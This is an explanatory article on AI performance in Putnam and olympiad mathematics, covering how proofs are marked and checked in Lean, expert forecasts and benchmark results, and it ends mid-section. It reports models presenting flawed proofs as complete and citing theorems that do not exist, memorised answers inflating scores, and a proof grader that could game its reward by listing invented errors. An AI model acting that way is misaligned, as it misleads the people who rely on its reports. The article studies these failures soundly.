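# AI and Putnam-level competition mathematics: what was forecast, how it was measured and what has been solved

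## What would it mean for an AI to solve the Putnam exam on its own?

The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, or Putnam exam, is a yearly contest for undergraduates in North America. It dates from 1938, and the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs it. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students from more than a hundred countries. Both set short problems that need little specialist knowledge but usually require an idea the contestant hasn't been taught, and both require proofs. They are attractive tests of machine reasoning because the problems are new each year, people outside the AI companies write them, and an AI's results can be compared with those of thousands of strong students. But a claim that an AI system has "solved the Putnam" can mean anything from giving a few correct numerical answers to writing twelve full proofs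 under exam conditions.

### The two contests

Up to 2025, students took the Putnam in two three-hour sessions on a Saturday in December, with six problems in the morning (A1 to A6) and six in the afternoon (B1 to B6). Each problem carries 10 points, for a maximum of 120, and the problem committee tries to order each session's problems by difficulty. Under the MAA's *Putnam Instructions for Supervisors* (2025), students may use pens, pencils, erasers and the paper on their desk, but not books, calculators or phones. The supervisor may not clarify a problem or define a word in it.

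The marking is close to all-or-nothing. It is described in *A Conversation About the Putnam Competition* (2017) by Kedlaya, who had graded the exam, and Savitt and Walden, who had written problems for it. Graders almost always give 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 and avoid marks from 3 to 7. With half an hour per problem, there is usually one key idea. A student who finds it and writes it up properly gets 8 or more, and one who misses it gets 2 at best.

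Most entrants therefore score very little. The MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026) lists 4,329 participants for December 2025, a count that the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) revised to 4,335. The best score was 110 out of 120. The mean was about 10 points, the value of one solved problem, and the median was 2. About 1,700 students, roughly 40% of the field, scored zero. The median is often zero, according to Georgia Tech's *Putnam Competition* page, so 2025 was not an unusually low-scoring year.

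A participant with eight perfect solutions and four blanks would have scored 80 of 120 points and placed 19th. The remaining 40 points are harder to earn because the problems vary so much in difficulty. Among the top 507 participants, 412 got full marks on A1, but only six did on A6, and 455 submitted nothing for A6.

The next exam, in December 2026, has a new timetable. Colorado Mesa University's *The Putnam Competition* lists four 90-minute sessions of three problems each, and students who leave the room during a session may not return to it. The sessions will also run at the same time across the continent. According to Georgia Tech, the MAA said it made these changes in anticipation of the challenges AI poses to the contest's security.

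The IMO has six problems worth 7 points each, 42 in all. Contestants get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Partial credit matters more than on the Putnam. On the first problem of 2024, 413 students got all 7 points and another 167 got between 1 and 6. About half the contestants receive medals, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3, so the cut-offs change with the difficulty of the paper. Gold required 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A contestant can score 35 with one problem left blank, so a company's announcement of a gold-medal result doesn't necessarily mean that its AI solved every problem. Tabnak's *آمریکا با چینیها هم به چین نرسید* (2026), an Iranian news report on that year's olympiad in Shanghai, counts 666 students from 117 teams and mentions two perfect scores on the American team alone.

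### An answer and a proof

Problem A2 of the 2025 Putnam asks for the largest a and the smallest b such that

a·x(π − x) ≤ sin x ≤ b·x(π − x)

for every x from 0 to π. The expression x(π − x) describes a parabola that, like the sine curve, is zero at both ends of the interval and highest in the middle. The question is how closely two scaled copies of the parabola can enclose the sine.

A quick way to start is to examine the ratio sin x / (x(π − x)). As x approaches 0, sin x / x approaches 1, so the ratio approaches 1/π, about 0.318. At x = π/2, sin x is 1 and x(π − x) is π²/4, so the ratio is 4/π², about 0.405. So a cannot be larger than 1/π, and b cannot be smaller than 4/π². Anyone who has seen a few problems of this kind will correctly guess that these bounds are the answers.

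The guess takes a couple of minutes. It shows that no better constants are possible, but it doesn't prove that these work. The ratio might fall below 1/π or rise above 4/π² somewhere between the two test points, in which case the true a would be smaller or the true b larger. Computing the ratio at a thousand values of x makes that look unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Bhargava, Kedlaya and Ng (2025), in *Solutions to the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, give a short proof by Catalin Zara that closes the gap. Replacing x by π − x leaves the inequalities as they were, so it is enough to treat x between 0 and π/2. On that range the cosine curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, and so it lies on or above the straight line joining its endpoints:

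cos t ≥ 1 − 2t/π.

Integrating both sides from 0 to x turns the left side into sin x and the right side into x − x²/π, which is x(π − x)/π. That is the lower bound. For the upper bound, the sine is concave too, so sin t ≥ (2√2/π)·t for t between 0 and π/4. Putting this into the identity sin x = 1 − 2 sin²(π/4 − x/2) gives

sin x ≤ 1 − (16/π²)(π/4 − x/2)² = (4/π²)·x(π − x),

and the problem is finished. One of the two proofs in the MAA's *Putnam 2025 Solutions* (2026) takes a longer route with derivatives and shows that the ratio rises all the way from 0 to π/2.

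On this problem, 258 of the top 507 students got full marks and 93 got a 3, a high number for a mark that graders are supposed to avoid. The MAA table doesn't include reasons for the 3s. A plausible guess is that these students found the correct constants but gave only part of the proof.

A final-answer benchmark marks only the number or expression at the end, so it would give full credit for 1/π and 4/π² however a model got them. Such a test suits other problems from the same exam even less. A3 asks which of two players can force a win and B3 is a yes-or-no question, so a random guess on either would be right half the time. A1, A6, B1, B2, B4 and B5 ask only for a proof, so they have no final answer to mark.

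### What Lean checks

The argument above is a natural-language proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose. A person or a model has to judge whether each step holds and whether the steps left out really are obvious. A formal proof is written in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. Most of the systems that matter here use Lean, a proof language with its own checker, and Mathlib, its library of known mathematics. The same problem can exist in both forms. For example, the dataset behind *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) covers Putnam-style problems, with 576 prose solutions written by language models and marked from 0 to 10, and a companion set of Lean versions.

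To use Lean on a Putnam problem, a person or a program first translates the English question into a Lean statement. The prover then writes a proof of that statement, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and theorems already proved. Unless the checker has a bug, nobody has to read an accepted proof to know that the formal statement follows from the axioms.

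This certainty requires a great deal of writing. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), a commentary by a company that built a Lean prover and ran it on the 2025 exam, gives an example from A2. After a shift of the variable, the upper bound becomes the claim that cos x never exceeds 1 − 4x²/π² between 0 and π/2. This is obvious from a graph, but proving it was one of the two heaviest parts of the formal proofs of A2 and B2. For A5, an argument that the company's mathematicians could sketch in a couple of paragraphs took 2,054 lines. The problems that are easy for a student can be quite different from those that are easy for a Lean prover, so the number of problems solved in Lean is not directly comparable with a human score.

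Lean does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the English one. For example, Mathlib defines any number divided by zero as zero. Suppose someone formalises A2 as the claim that sin x / (x(π − x)) is at least 1/π on the whole interval, endpoints included. A mathematician would take the value at x = 0 to be the limit, 1/π, but in Lean it is 0, so the statement is false. Other mistakes in formalisation can make a hard problem trivial. When a problem says "find", the Lean statement may already contain the answer, so an AI that proves the statement does not have to find it.

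A proof can also pass the checker without settling the problem if it makes extra assumptions. The GitHub user svv232 (2026) posted *Putnam 2025-A2*, described in its title as a machine-verified proof of this same problem. It compiles, but it lists two axioms, described as concavity lemmas comparing the sine with a parabola, and that comparison is more or less what A2 asks for. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so this kind of gap is easy to find if someone checks.

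### Five conditions for an autonomous solution

An AI result is comparable with a student's only if the system had not seen the problems beforehand, kept to the students' time limit, had no human help and produced complete proofs that someone independent of the developer graded. A correct Lean proof mostly settles whether the solution is complete, but it doesn't show how long the search took, what the system had already read or whether a person helped.

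Unseen problems matter because of contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data or search results. A model that has read a solution can reproduce it, and the result looks the same as reasoning. Putnam problems stay unseen only briefly. Entrants in 2025 pledged not to discuss the questions until 7 p.m. Central time on the day of the exam, according to the University of Minnesota's *86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2025). Kedlaya's *Putnam archive*, the best-known collection of past papers, withholds new problems and solutions until just before midnight Pacific time on the following Monday. From then on, a system with web access can look them up, and later models may well have the solutions in their training data.

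Even on the day of the exam, a problem may not be entirely new. Byron Walden, one of the problem setters, said in 2017 that A2 of that year turned out to have appeared in the Indian olympiad a few years before. Bhargava and colleagues point out that A5 of 2025 is a known theorem of Niven, which de Bruijn proved independently in a 1970 paper. Students may also happen to remember a problem, but a language model has been trained on far more old mathematics than any student has read, so accidental repeats probably help the model more.

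The time limit matters because many contest problems can be solved with enough searching. A student has three hours for the six problems in each session and cannot keep working on an unfinished morning problem in the afternoon. Developers sometimes apply a looser limit. Axiom says that its system finished eight of the twelve problems by 4 p.m. Pacific time, the end of the exam day, which would let it work on morning problems through lunch and the second session. Clock time is an imperfect measure because a company can run hundreds of copies of a model at once, but a limit still prevents a developer from running a system for a week and reporting the result as an exam score.

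The absence of human help is the hardest condition to check from outside, because help can be less obvious than a hint. A mathematician who reads fifty attempts and submits the best one has helped, since students must decide for themselves which of their ideas are sound. An engineer who adjusts the system's settings after seeing the problem has also helped, and so has a translator who chooses a Lean statement that happens to make the proof easier. A system that calls Lean and corrects its errors has no human help, but the exam rules deny students this aid, so a fair comparison should mention it.

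Completeness matters more on the Putnam than on most tests because of how it is marked. The instructions that supervisors read aloud require students to present all necessary steps of a proof, and a solution without its central step will usually get 2 points or fewer. Language models write fluent mathematical prose whether or not the argument works, so a missing step can be hard to spot.

That is also why the grader should have no stake in the result. Students' papers carry a number instead of a name. Professors mark them against a prepared key, and, as Kedlaya and colleagues explain, the directors recheck the papers of roughly the top 200. A developer that grades its own system knows whose work it is reading and would like to give it a 10. Formal proofs reduce the problem, since anyone can rerun the checker on a published file, but an outsider still has to check that the Lean statement matches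 the exam question.

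## What did surveyed researchers and tournament forecasters expect?

The main forecasts about AI and the Putnam come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked them when an AI would "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition". It added a short note that the contest's problems have known solutions but are difficult for the best young mathematicians. The question didn't mention time limits, human help or grading, so respondents had to decide what would count.

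The best entrants set a high standard. Even eight perfect solutions, enough for 19th place in 2025, would arguably have fallen short of it.

AI Impacts also asked when the milestone would be "feasible", a weaker condition than having been achieved. It counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, and it told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. A forecast could therefore be correct even if nobody ever entered an AI in the Putnam, and the feasible date could fall up to a year before the first demonstration.

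### The date moves from 2050 to within ten years

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. Each respondent saw only some of the 32 milestones, and 45 answered the question about the Putnam. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that milestone within 33.8 years, or by early 2050.

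The researchers expected only one of the 32 milestones to take longer than the Putnam. They thought AI would need 43.4 years to routinely prove new theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Writing a bestselling novel was about as distant as the Putnam, at 33 years. They expected AI to reach 20 of the milestones within a decade and machines to beat people at every task in 45 years.

Some accounts give 2051 instead of 2050. That year comes from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on how the survey forecasts had held up. Alexander took the median of the dates by which individual researchers gave even odds, while Grace and colleagues fitted curves to all the answers. The two methods agree closely here, but they don't always.

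By the summer of 2022, the median forecast for the Putnam in Alexander's table was 2027, 24 years earlier than the forecast from six years before. The forecast dates for most milestones moved later, and the median change across milestones was a delay of three years.

The third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates for each task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists six tasks that the combined forecast put more than ten years away. The Putnam isn't one of them, so the forecast gave AI at least an even chance of succeeding at it by 2033. The list does include proving publishable theorems, at 22 years, and solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, at 27.

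The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, charts the tasks in order of expected date. The Putnam comes after writing a bestselling novel and assembling any LEGO set, but before a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres. Another chart orders the milestones by how much their expected dates changed between 2022 and 2023, and the Putnam had one of the largest shifts towards an earlier date.

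Alexander's 2027 is a median of direct answers, while the later date in the 2023 charts comes from fitted curves, so the gap between them doesn't show that researchers had become more cautious. On the fitted curves, they became more optimistic. The wider sample doesn't explain this change. AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but the Putnam date from respondents in the original two differed from the others' by only about three weeks.

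### How three answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 30. AI Impacts then looked for a smooth curve F(t), the chance that the milestone is feasible within t years, that passes as close as possible to the three points. It used the gamma distribution, for which

F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k)·θᵏ)) ∫₀ᵗ sᵏ⁻¹ e^(−s/θ) ds.

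Here k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Two adjustable numbers can't usually match three points exactly, so the fit minimises the squared errors. The last step is to average the curves of all n respondents at each point in time:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The published date is when this average reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the averaged curve the "aggregate forecast".

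An invented example shows how this differs from averaging dates. Suppose three researchers give the milestone a 50% chance of being reached within 5, 10 and 100 years respectively. If each forecast follows the simplest gamma curve (k = 1), the chance that the milestone has not been reached halves every 5, 10 or 100 years. After 12.7 years, the three chances of success are about 83%, 59% and 8%. These average 50%, so the combined forecast is 12.7 years. The median of the three dates is 10 years and the mean is about 38.

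Averaging the curves keeps a very late answer from dominating the result. Some people answered "never", which AI Impacts entered in 2023 as 100 million years, and those entries would have made a mean of the dates meaningless. In the averaged curve, such an answer adds roughly zero probability at every relevant date, which delays the combined forecast, but not by millions of years.

A single date doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. A combined forecast of 2050 could come from 45 people who all expect roughly 2050, or from two groups, one expecting success in 15 years and the other in a century.

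### Why the form of the question matters

AI Impacts asked for the three pairs of years and probabilities in two ways. It gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in the 2023 survey, and asked for the probabilities. If people had settled beliefs, both forms would produce the same curve.

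Respondents give later dates when asked how likely an event is by fixed years than when asked when it will reach fixed probabilities. In 2023, the forecast date for even odds that machines would outperform people at every task was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities. In 2016, respondents given fixed probabilities gave times about 29% shorter on that question, after adjusting for differences such as region and seniority. AI Impacts weights the two forms equally because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

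The surveys don't establish why this happens. One likely reason is that a list of time spans running up to 50 years makes distant dates seem reasonable, and another is that people tend to give middling percentages when they are unsure. In an example Alexander gives from 2016, researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of grouping unfamiliar images into classes said about 2020, while those asked for its chance by 2026 said 50%.

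The fixed-year form has a further weakness for the Putnam, because the earliest year it covers is a decade away. By 2022 many researchers expected success sooner than that, and it was hard to tell from their answers whether they meant three years or eight. The estimated timing within that decade therefore depended on the shape of the gamma curve.

### Was 2027 a real forecast?

The even-odds date of 2027 given in 2022 is less impressive than it looks beside the 2016 answer, because half of the 32 milestones in Alexander's table for 2022 have the same date. They include folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set, and playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Another six are dated 2032, and publishable theorems are dated 2037. Many of the researchers were apparently choosing among dates five, ten and fifteen years away.

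The poker answer counts especially against the forecasts, since Alexander's judges ruled that an AI had met that milestone in 2019. AI Impacts had kept it on the list so that the surveys would match. Respondents may have taken the question to mean something harder than what had already been done. To check this, Alexander looked at five milestones that had not been met when the 2022 survey closed but that ChatGPT met about three months later. The researchers had predicted that those would take between four and ten years.

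Alexander compares this to Platt's law, the observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years after the date of the forecast. The default seems to be shorter for smaller milestones. If researchers say "five years" to mean "hard, but people are making progress", they will give the same answer in 2016 and 2022, and whether they are right will depend mostly on when they were asked.

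The 2022 Putnam date is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. The move from about 35 years to five suggests that researchers had stopped seeing the contest as a remote goal, but not that they could predict whether AI would master it before laundry. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 group expected AI to meet the milestones and the order in which it met them.

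### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, had 169 participants, some of them domain experts and others superforecasters (people with a documented record of accurate forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute organised it to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other to change their forecasts. Most of its 172 questions were about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, but a few were about AI benchmarks.

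One of these questions asked in what year an AI would win a gold medal at the IMO. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* counts the gold-level performances of July 2025 as that event. This could be disputed, since an AI can reach a gold-level score without receiving a medal. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of it happening by July 2025, and domain experts 8.6%.

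Both groups also underestimated progress on three language-model benchmarks: MATH (school contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions testing knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts).

| What the forecasters were predicting | Superforecasters' probability for the actual outcome | Domain experts' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
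| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 tries, so a single miss at that probability doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. The experts' forecasts were closer on all four questions, and multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour them by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent. The true advantage is much smaller because the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores.

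Over all 38 questions that had resolved, however, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The result on AI is therefore a reason to listen to AI experts about AI benchmarks, but not to prefer experts generally.

### Other forecasts of MATH scores

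MATH is a 2021 benchmark of 12,500 problems from American school contests. It is graded on final answers only, and its problems are easier than most Putnam problems, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could write a Putnam proof. But in 2022 forecasters had a series of published scores for MATH and no such series for the Putnam.

In August 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt set up a forecasting contest on MATH and three other benchmarks. The best score on MATH at the time was about 7%. The forecasters' central prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model had reached 50.3% by then. They had not expected scores of about 50% until 2025.

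The opposite case is a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines its users' predictions. The community forecast for the top MATH score was 0.95, and the result was 0.948. This close match may not reflect forecasting skill, because OpenAI published a score of 94.8% for its o1 model in September 2024, and anyone who forecast after that could have looked it up and added a little. A match this close would be impressive in a forecast from 2021 or 2022, when it was hard to predict how quickly scores would rise.

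The same caution applies to comparing the tournament with later forecasts. Its participants made their forecasts in 2022, about three years before the IMO result of July 2025. A forecaster in 2024 had far more evidence, and there was far less time for something unexpected to happen.

### Why were the forecasts too late?

One explanation is that forecasters extended old trends and missed an acceleration. This fits Steinhardt's contest well, since the predicted rise from 7% to 12.7% in a year is what someone might expect from steady progress, and the actual rise was more than seven times as large. It fits the IMO question less well, because in 2022 there were hardly any AI scores on full IMO papers to extrapolate from.

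Over the tournament's 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. Trend extrapolation is therefore a good default, but it can fail badly when a new method arrives, as seems to have happened in contest mathematics.

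The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology is a poor explanation for their error on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did.

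Lack of knowledge probably explains part of why the forecasts were low. The domain experts gave IMO gold a probability of 8.6%, nearly four times the superforecasters' figure, which is consistent with familiarity with AI helping. But 8.6% is still low, and AI experts don't necessarily know much about automated theorem proving. The AI Impacts surveys have the same limitation. Their respondents published on machine learning of all kinds, and many, as Alexander points out, worked on things like computer vision or robot arms, so they may have had no particular reason to know how close language models were to writing an olympiad proof.

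Many respondents also seem to have answered quickly. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes. In 2023, roughly one respondent in thirteen gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because a milestone stays achieved once reached. AI Impacts removed those answers. Other respondents may also have formed their opinions on the spot, and the large effect of the question's form suggests that many did.

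The wording of the Putnam question may have led people without a detailed view to give late dates. It described the contest as difficult for the best young mathematicians, and such people would naturally use human difficulty as a guide to machine difficulty. The 2016 answers fit this explanation, since they put the Putnam, publishable mathematics and bestselling novels all more than 30 years away, and very few people can do any of the three. Human difficulty was a poor guide. Alexander notes that laundry folding was still unsolved when ChatGPT was writing school essays.

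The last explanation is that forecasters thought AI could do the mathematics but doubted that a laboratory would try. This can't explain the date from the 2016 survey if respondents followed the instructions, since "feasible" excluded that consideration. It could matter for the tournament, where somebody had to run a system on the IMO and publish the result. But if it was the main reason, forecasters should have done much better on MATH, a benchmark that laboratories reported routinely. They gave the MATH outcome higher but still low probabilities, 9.3% and 21.4%. Doubts about whether laboratories would try may have lowered the IMO forecasts somewhat, but both groups also underestimated how fast the models would improve.

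## What do benchmarks of written answers and proofs show?

Measurements of that improvement vary widely, partly because some benchmarks mark only the final answer and others mark the whole proof. The choice of problems matters just as much. In 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 87% of the marks on a set of Putnam-style problems and 25% on the US olympiad, even though human graders marked full proofs both times.

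### Final answers to old problems

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2023 and marks only the final answers. A program checks whether the expression the model put in a box at the end equals the correct one, so it accepts 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer.

Many Putnam problems don't have a single expression as their answer, so the researchers added a last step to 221 of them. In one original problem, the solver must find which positive integers n have a certain property, and the answer is 1 and every number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. In the benchmark's version, the solver must give the sum of the first k such integers, which is 2k² − 4k + 3. The solver still has to find the pattern but doesn't have to prove it.

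OpenAI's o1-preview did best in the main test, getting 219 of the 522 answers right (41.9%). GPT-4o got 19% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16%, while most of the smaller open models scored below 10%.

The problems and their solutions had been online for years, so the models had probably been trained on many of them. To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues wrote programs that produce altered versions of 100 problems. They changed both constants and variable names in 37 problems and only the variable names in the other 63, and they also rephrased the text. For example, one original problem is to count the points on a grid running from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral, and the answer is 10,053. In an altered version, the grid runs to 4680 and the answer is 23,398.

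| Model | Correct on the 100 originals | Correct on the altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 51 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | 33 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 | 27 |

These are averages over five runs. Of the 21 models in the full table, 18 did worse on the altered problems. Between the original and altered versions of the same 100 problems, o1-preview's score fell by eight percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a fall of 19.6 points, but this figure seems to be measured from the model's 41.9% on all 522 problems.

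The gap is fairly good evidence of memorisation. A student who understood the spiral problem could answer either version, since the count is 5N − 2 for a grid running from 0 to N. But the score may also have fallen because the new wording is less clear or because larger numbers make arithmetic errors more likely. We also can't tell from a fall of eight points which of the 51 correct answers o1-preview remembered.

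The gap can also understate memorisation. The answer is unchanged in 63 of the altered problems, so a model can get these right by repeating a memorised answer. Gulati and colleagues simulated contamination by training one model further, which raised its score from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the altered versions. The second rise was much smaller, as they point out, but the score still nearly tripled, so doing well on altered problems doesn't show that a model never saw the originals.

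The scores also include correct answers with almost no argument behind them. Problem A6 of the 2022 Putnam asks for the largest number m of equations that 2n suitably chosen numbers can satisfy. o1-preview's response gave 2n as an upper bound, since there are 2n variables, and then stated that the answer was n. This is correct and received full credit on the benchmark, but the response didn't show why m can't be between n and 2n. A Putnam grader would probably have given it 2 points or fewer. The 41.9% therefore can't be converted into about 50 points out of 120.

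Gulati and colleagues also tried to assess reasoning automatically. They fed each open model a reference solution piece by piece and counted how often it correctly predicted the next piece. On the MATH benchmark, this measure correlated at 0.66 with final-answer scores. However, it tests how well a model predicts somebody else's proof, so a model that would have taken a different valid route scores lower. To judge the model's own proof, a person or another model has to read it.

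### People mark the proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had people mark full proofs that AI models wrote for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's strongest school students with six problems worth 7 points each. The team started testing models within hours of the problems' release and eventually tested eleven. Each model tried every problem four times, with instructions to include all steps. The four judges had been on their national IMO teams or had reached the last stage of selection. Two judges marked each problem independently, using a scheme the team had prepared from solutions on a public forum. The judges didn't know which model had written which proof, although anonymity was incomplete for five models added later.

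Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or fewer out of 42, and only one of their 168 solutions received full marks. The best average was 12.6 points, or 30%, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May 2025, after the problems had become public. Gemini 2.5 Pro was next with 10.3 points, or about 25%. Petrov and colleagues count it as released before the problems, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper co-written by Dekoninck, reports that the best model released before them scored just below 5%. It is therefore unclear whether Gemini's score is free of contamination.

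The judges recorded the first serious error in each failed solution, and flawed logic was the most common type. Models generalized from a few small cases, or called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it. They often repeated the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited theorems that the judges could not find. Most of the models were good at algebra and arithmetic, and all nine correct solutions to the geometry problem relied on long calculations instead of geometric insight.

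Most of the models' solutions were wrong, but the models almost always presented them as complete proofs, so a reader who couldn't check the mathematics would have had little warning of the errors. The judges noted only two exceptions, both by OpenAI's o3. Students, by contrast, usually know when they haven't solved a problem.

Petrov and colleagues blame some of the errors on training that rewards models for a single boxed answer. Problem 5, for example, asks for all positive integers k that make a certain expression a whole number for every n, and the answer is every even k. The model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but boxed only the number 2 as its answer. If Petrov and colleagues are right, marking only final answers can make models worse at proofs as well as hide how bad they are.

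### Why the choice of problems matters

The same models did much better on the Putnam-like set, which Google DeepMind published in September 2025. Four mathematicians wrote 96 new problems, arranged them as eight mock Putnam exams and marked six models' 576 solutions. They expected every step of the reasoning, as graders would in a contest. Even so, their *Putnam-like dataset summary* reports that 46% of the solutions got all 10 points and only 15% got none.

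The mathematicians also gave the six models the 2024 Putnam exam and marked the answers by the same criteria. The table shows these results beside Petrov and colleagues' USAMO results, all as percentages of the available marks.

| Model | USAMO 2025 | Putnam 2024 | Putnam-like set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 72% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 19% | 37% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 38% | 60% |
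| o3-mini | 2% | 36% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original version) | 5% | 11% | 45% |

Every model scored lower on the real Putnam than on the imitation, although the real problems were already public. The mathematicians conclude that their set is somewhat easier. It is also narrower, since they left out geometry and combinatorics to suit the Lean versions. Of its 96 problems, 57 are in analysis.

The difference between the Putnam and the USAMO is harder to explain. *Putnam-like dataset summary* attributes a similar difference to the kind of problem: university contests often reward command of standard techniques, which language models have learned well, while school olympiads more often demand an original idea. Different graders and instructions may also contribute, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between o3-mini's average of less than 1 point out of 42 on the USAMO and 36% on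 the Putnam. A model could apparently be much closer to the level of a good undergraduate contestant than to that of a good school olympiad contestant.

Gemini's 72% on the 2024 Putnam corresponds to about 86 points out of 120, and the best student that year got 90. The comparison is unreliable because the mathematicians who graded Gemini's answers didn't have the official marking schemes. They used their own detailed schemes, which led to more mid-range scores than Putnam graders would give.

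### MathArena and the contests of 2025 and 2026

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, deals with contamination by testing models on contests soon after they take place. It normally runs each model four times on every problem and averages the scores. When the best models approach full marks on a contest, MathArena switches to harder or more recent ones. It publishes nearly all of the models' answers so that others can check them.

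*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the March 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. The best open model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, scored 60.7%. GPT-5.5 came out in April, after the problems had become public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in the same month as the contest, so contamination probably explains little of GPT-5.4's score.

Six problems are too few to rank models with similar scores, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which differ by little more than 1 point out of 42. But the rise since the previous year is far too large to be explained by the small sample, whether the earlier best score was 5% or 25%.

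MathArena also arranged for the official graders of the December 2025 Putnam to mark six sets of AI solutions. A DeepSeek model, running in the agent framework of DeepSeekMath-V2, got 86%, or about 103 points out of 120. The best student score was 110, according to the MAA. The graders knew that an AI had written the solutions, but not which one. They used the same marking schemes as for the students' papers, and marked the AI solutions in the second round, when they recheck the top scripts. The organisers of the Miklós Schweitzer, a Hungarian university contest, didn't tell the jury that any of the entries came from an AI.

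### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2*, by Shao, Luo and colleagues, in November 2025. The researchers wanted to reward a model for good proofs instead of correct answers, so they needed a grader that could mark thousands of proofs.

They began with 17,503 problems from the contest collections of Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians marked a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. The team then trained a grading model, which they call the verifier, to list the errors in a proof and give it a mark. If the mathematicians gave a proof the mark s and the verifier gave s′, the verifier's reward was

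1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct low mark while listing errors that aren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore asked mathematicians to rate the verifier's comments, and used the ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the listed errors exist and whether they justify the mark. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that inventing errors lowered the reward. The average rating of the comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, so they don't independently show that people would find the comments better.

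The next step was to train the model that writes the proofs. For each problem it produces a proof and an assessment of that proof, including a mark. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward was

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m.

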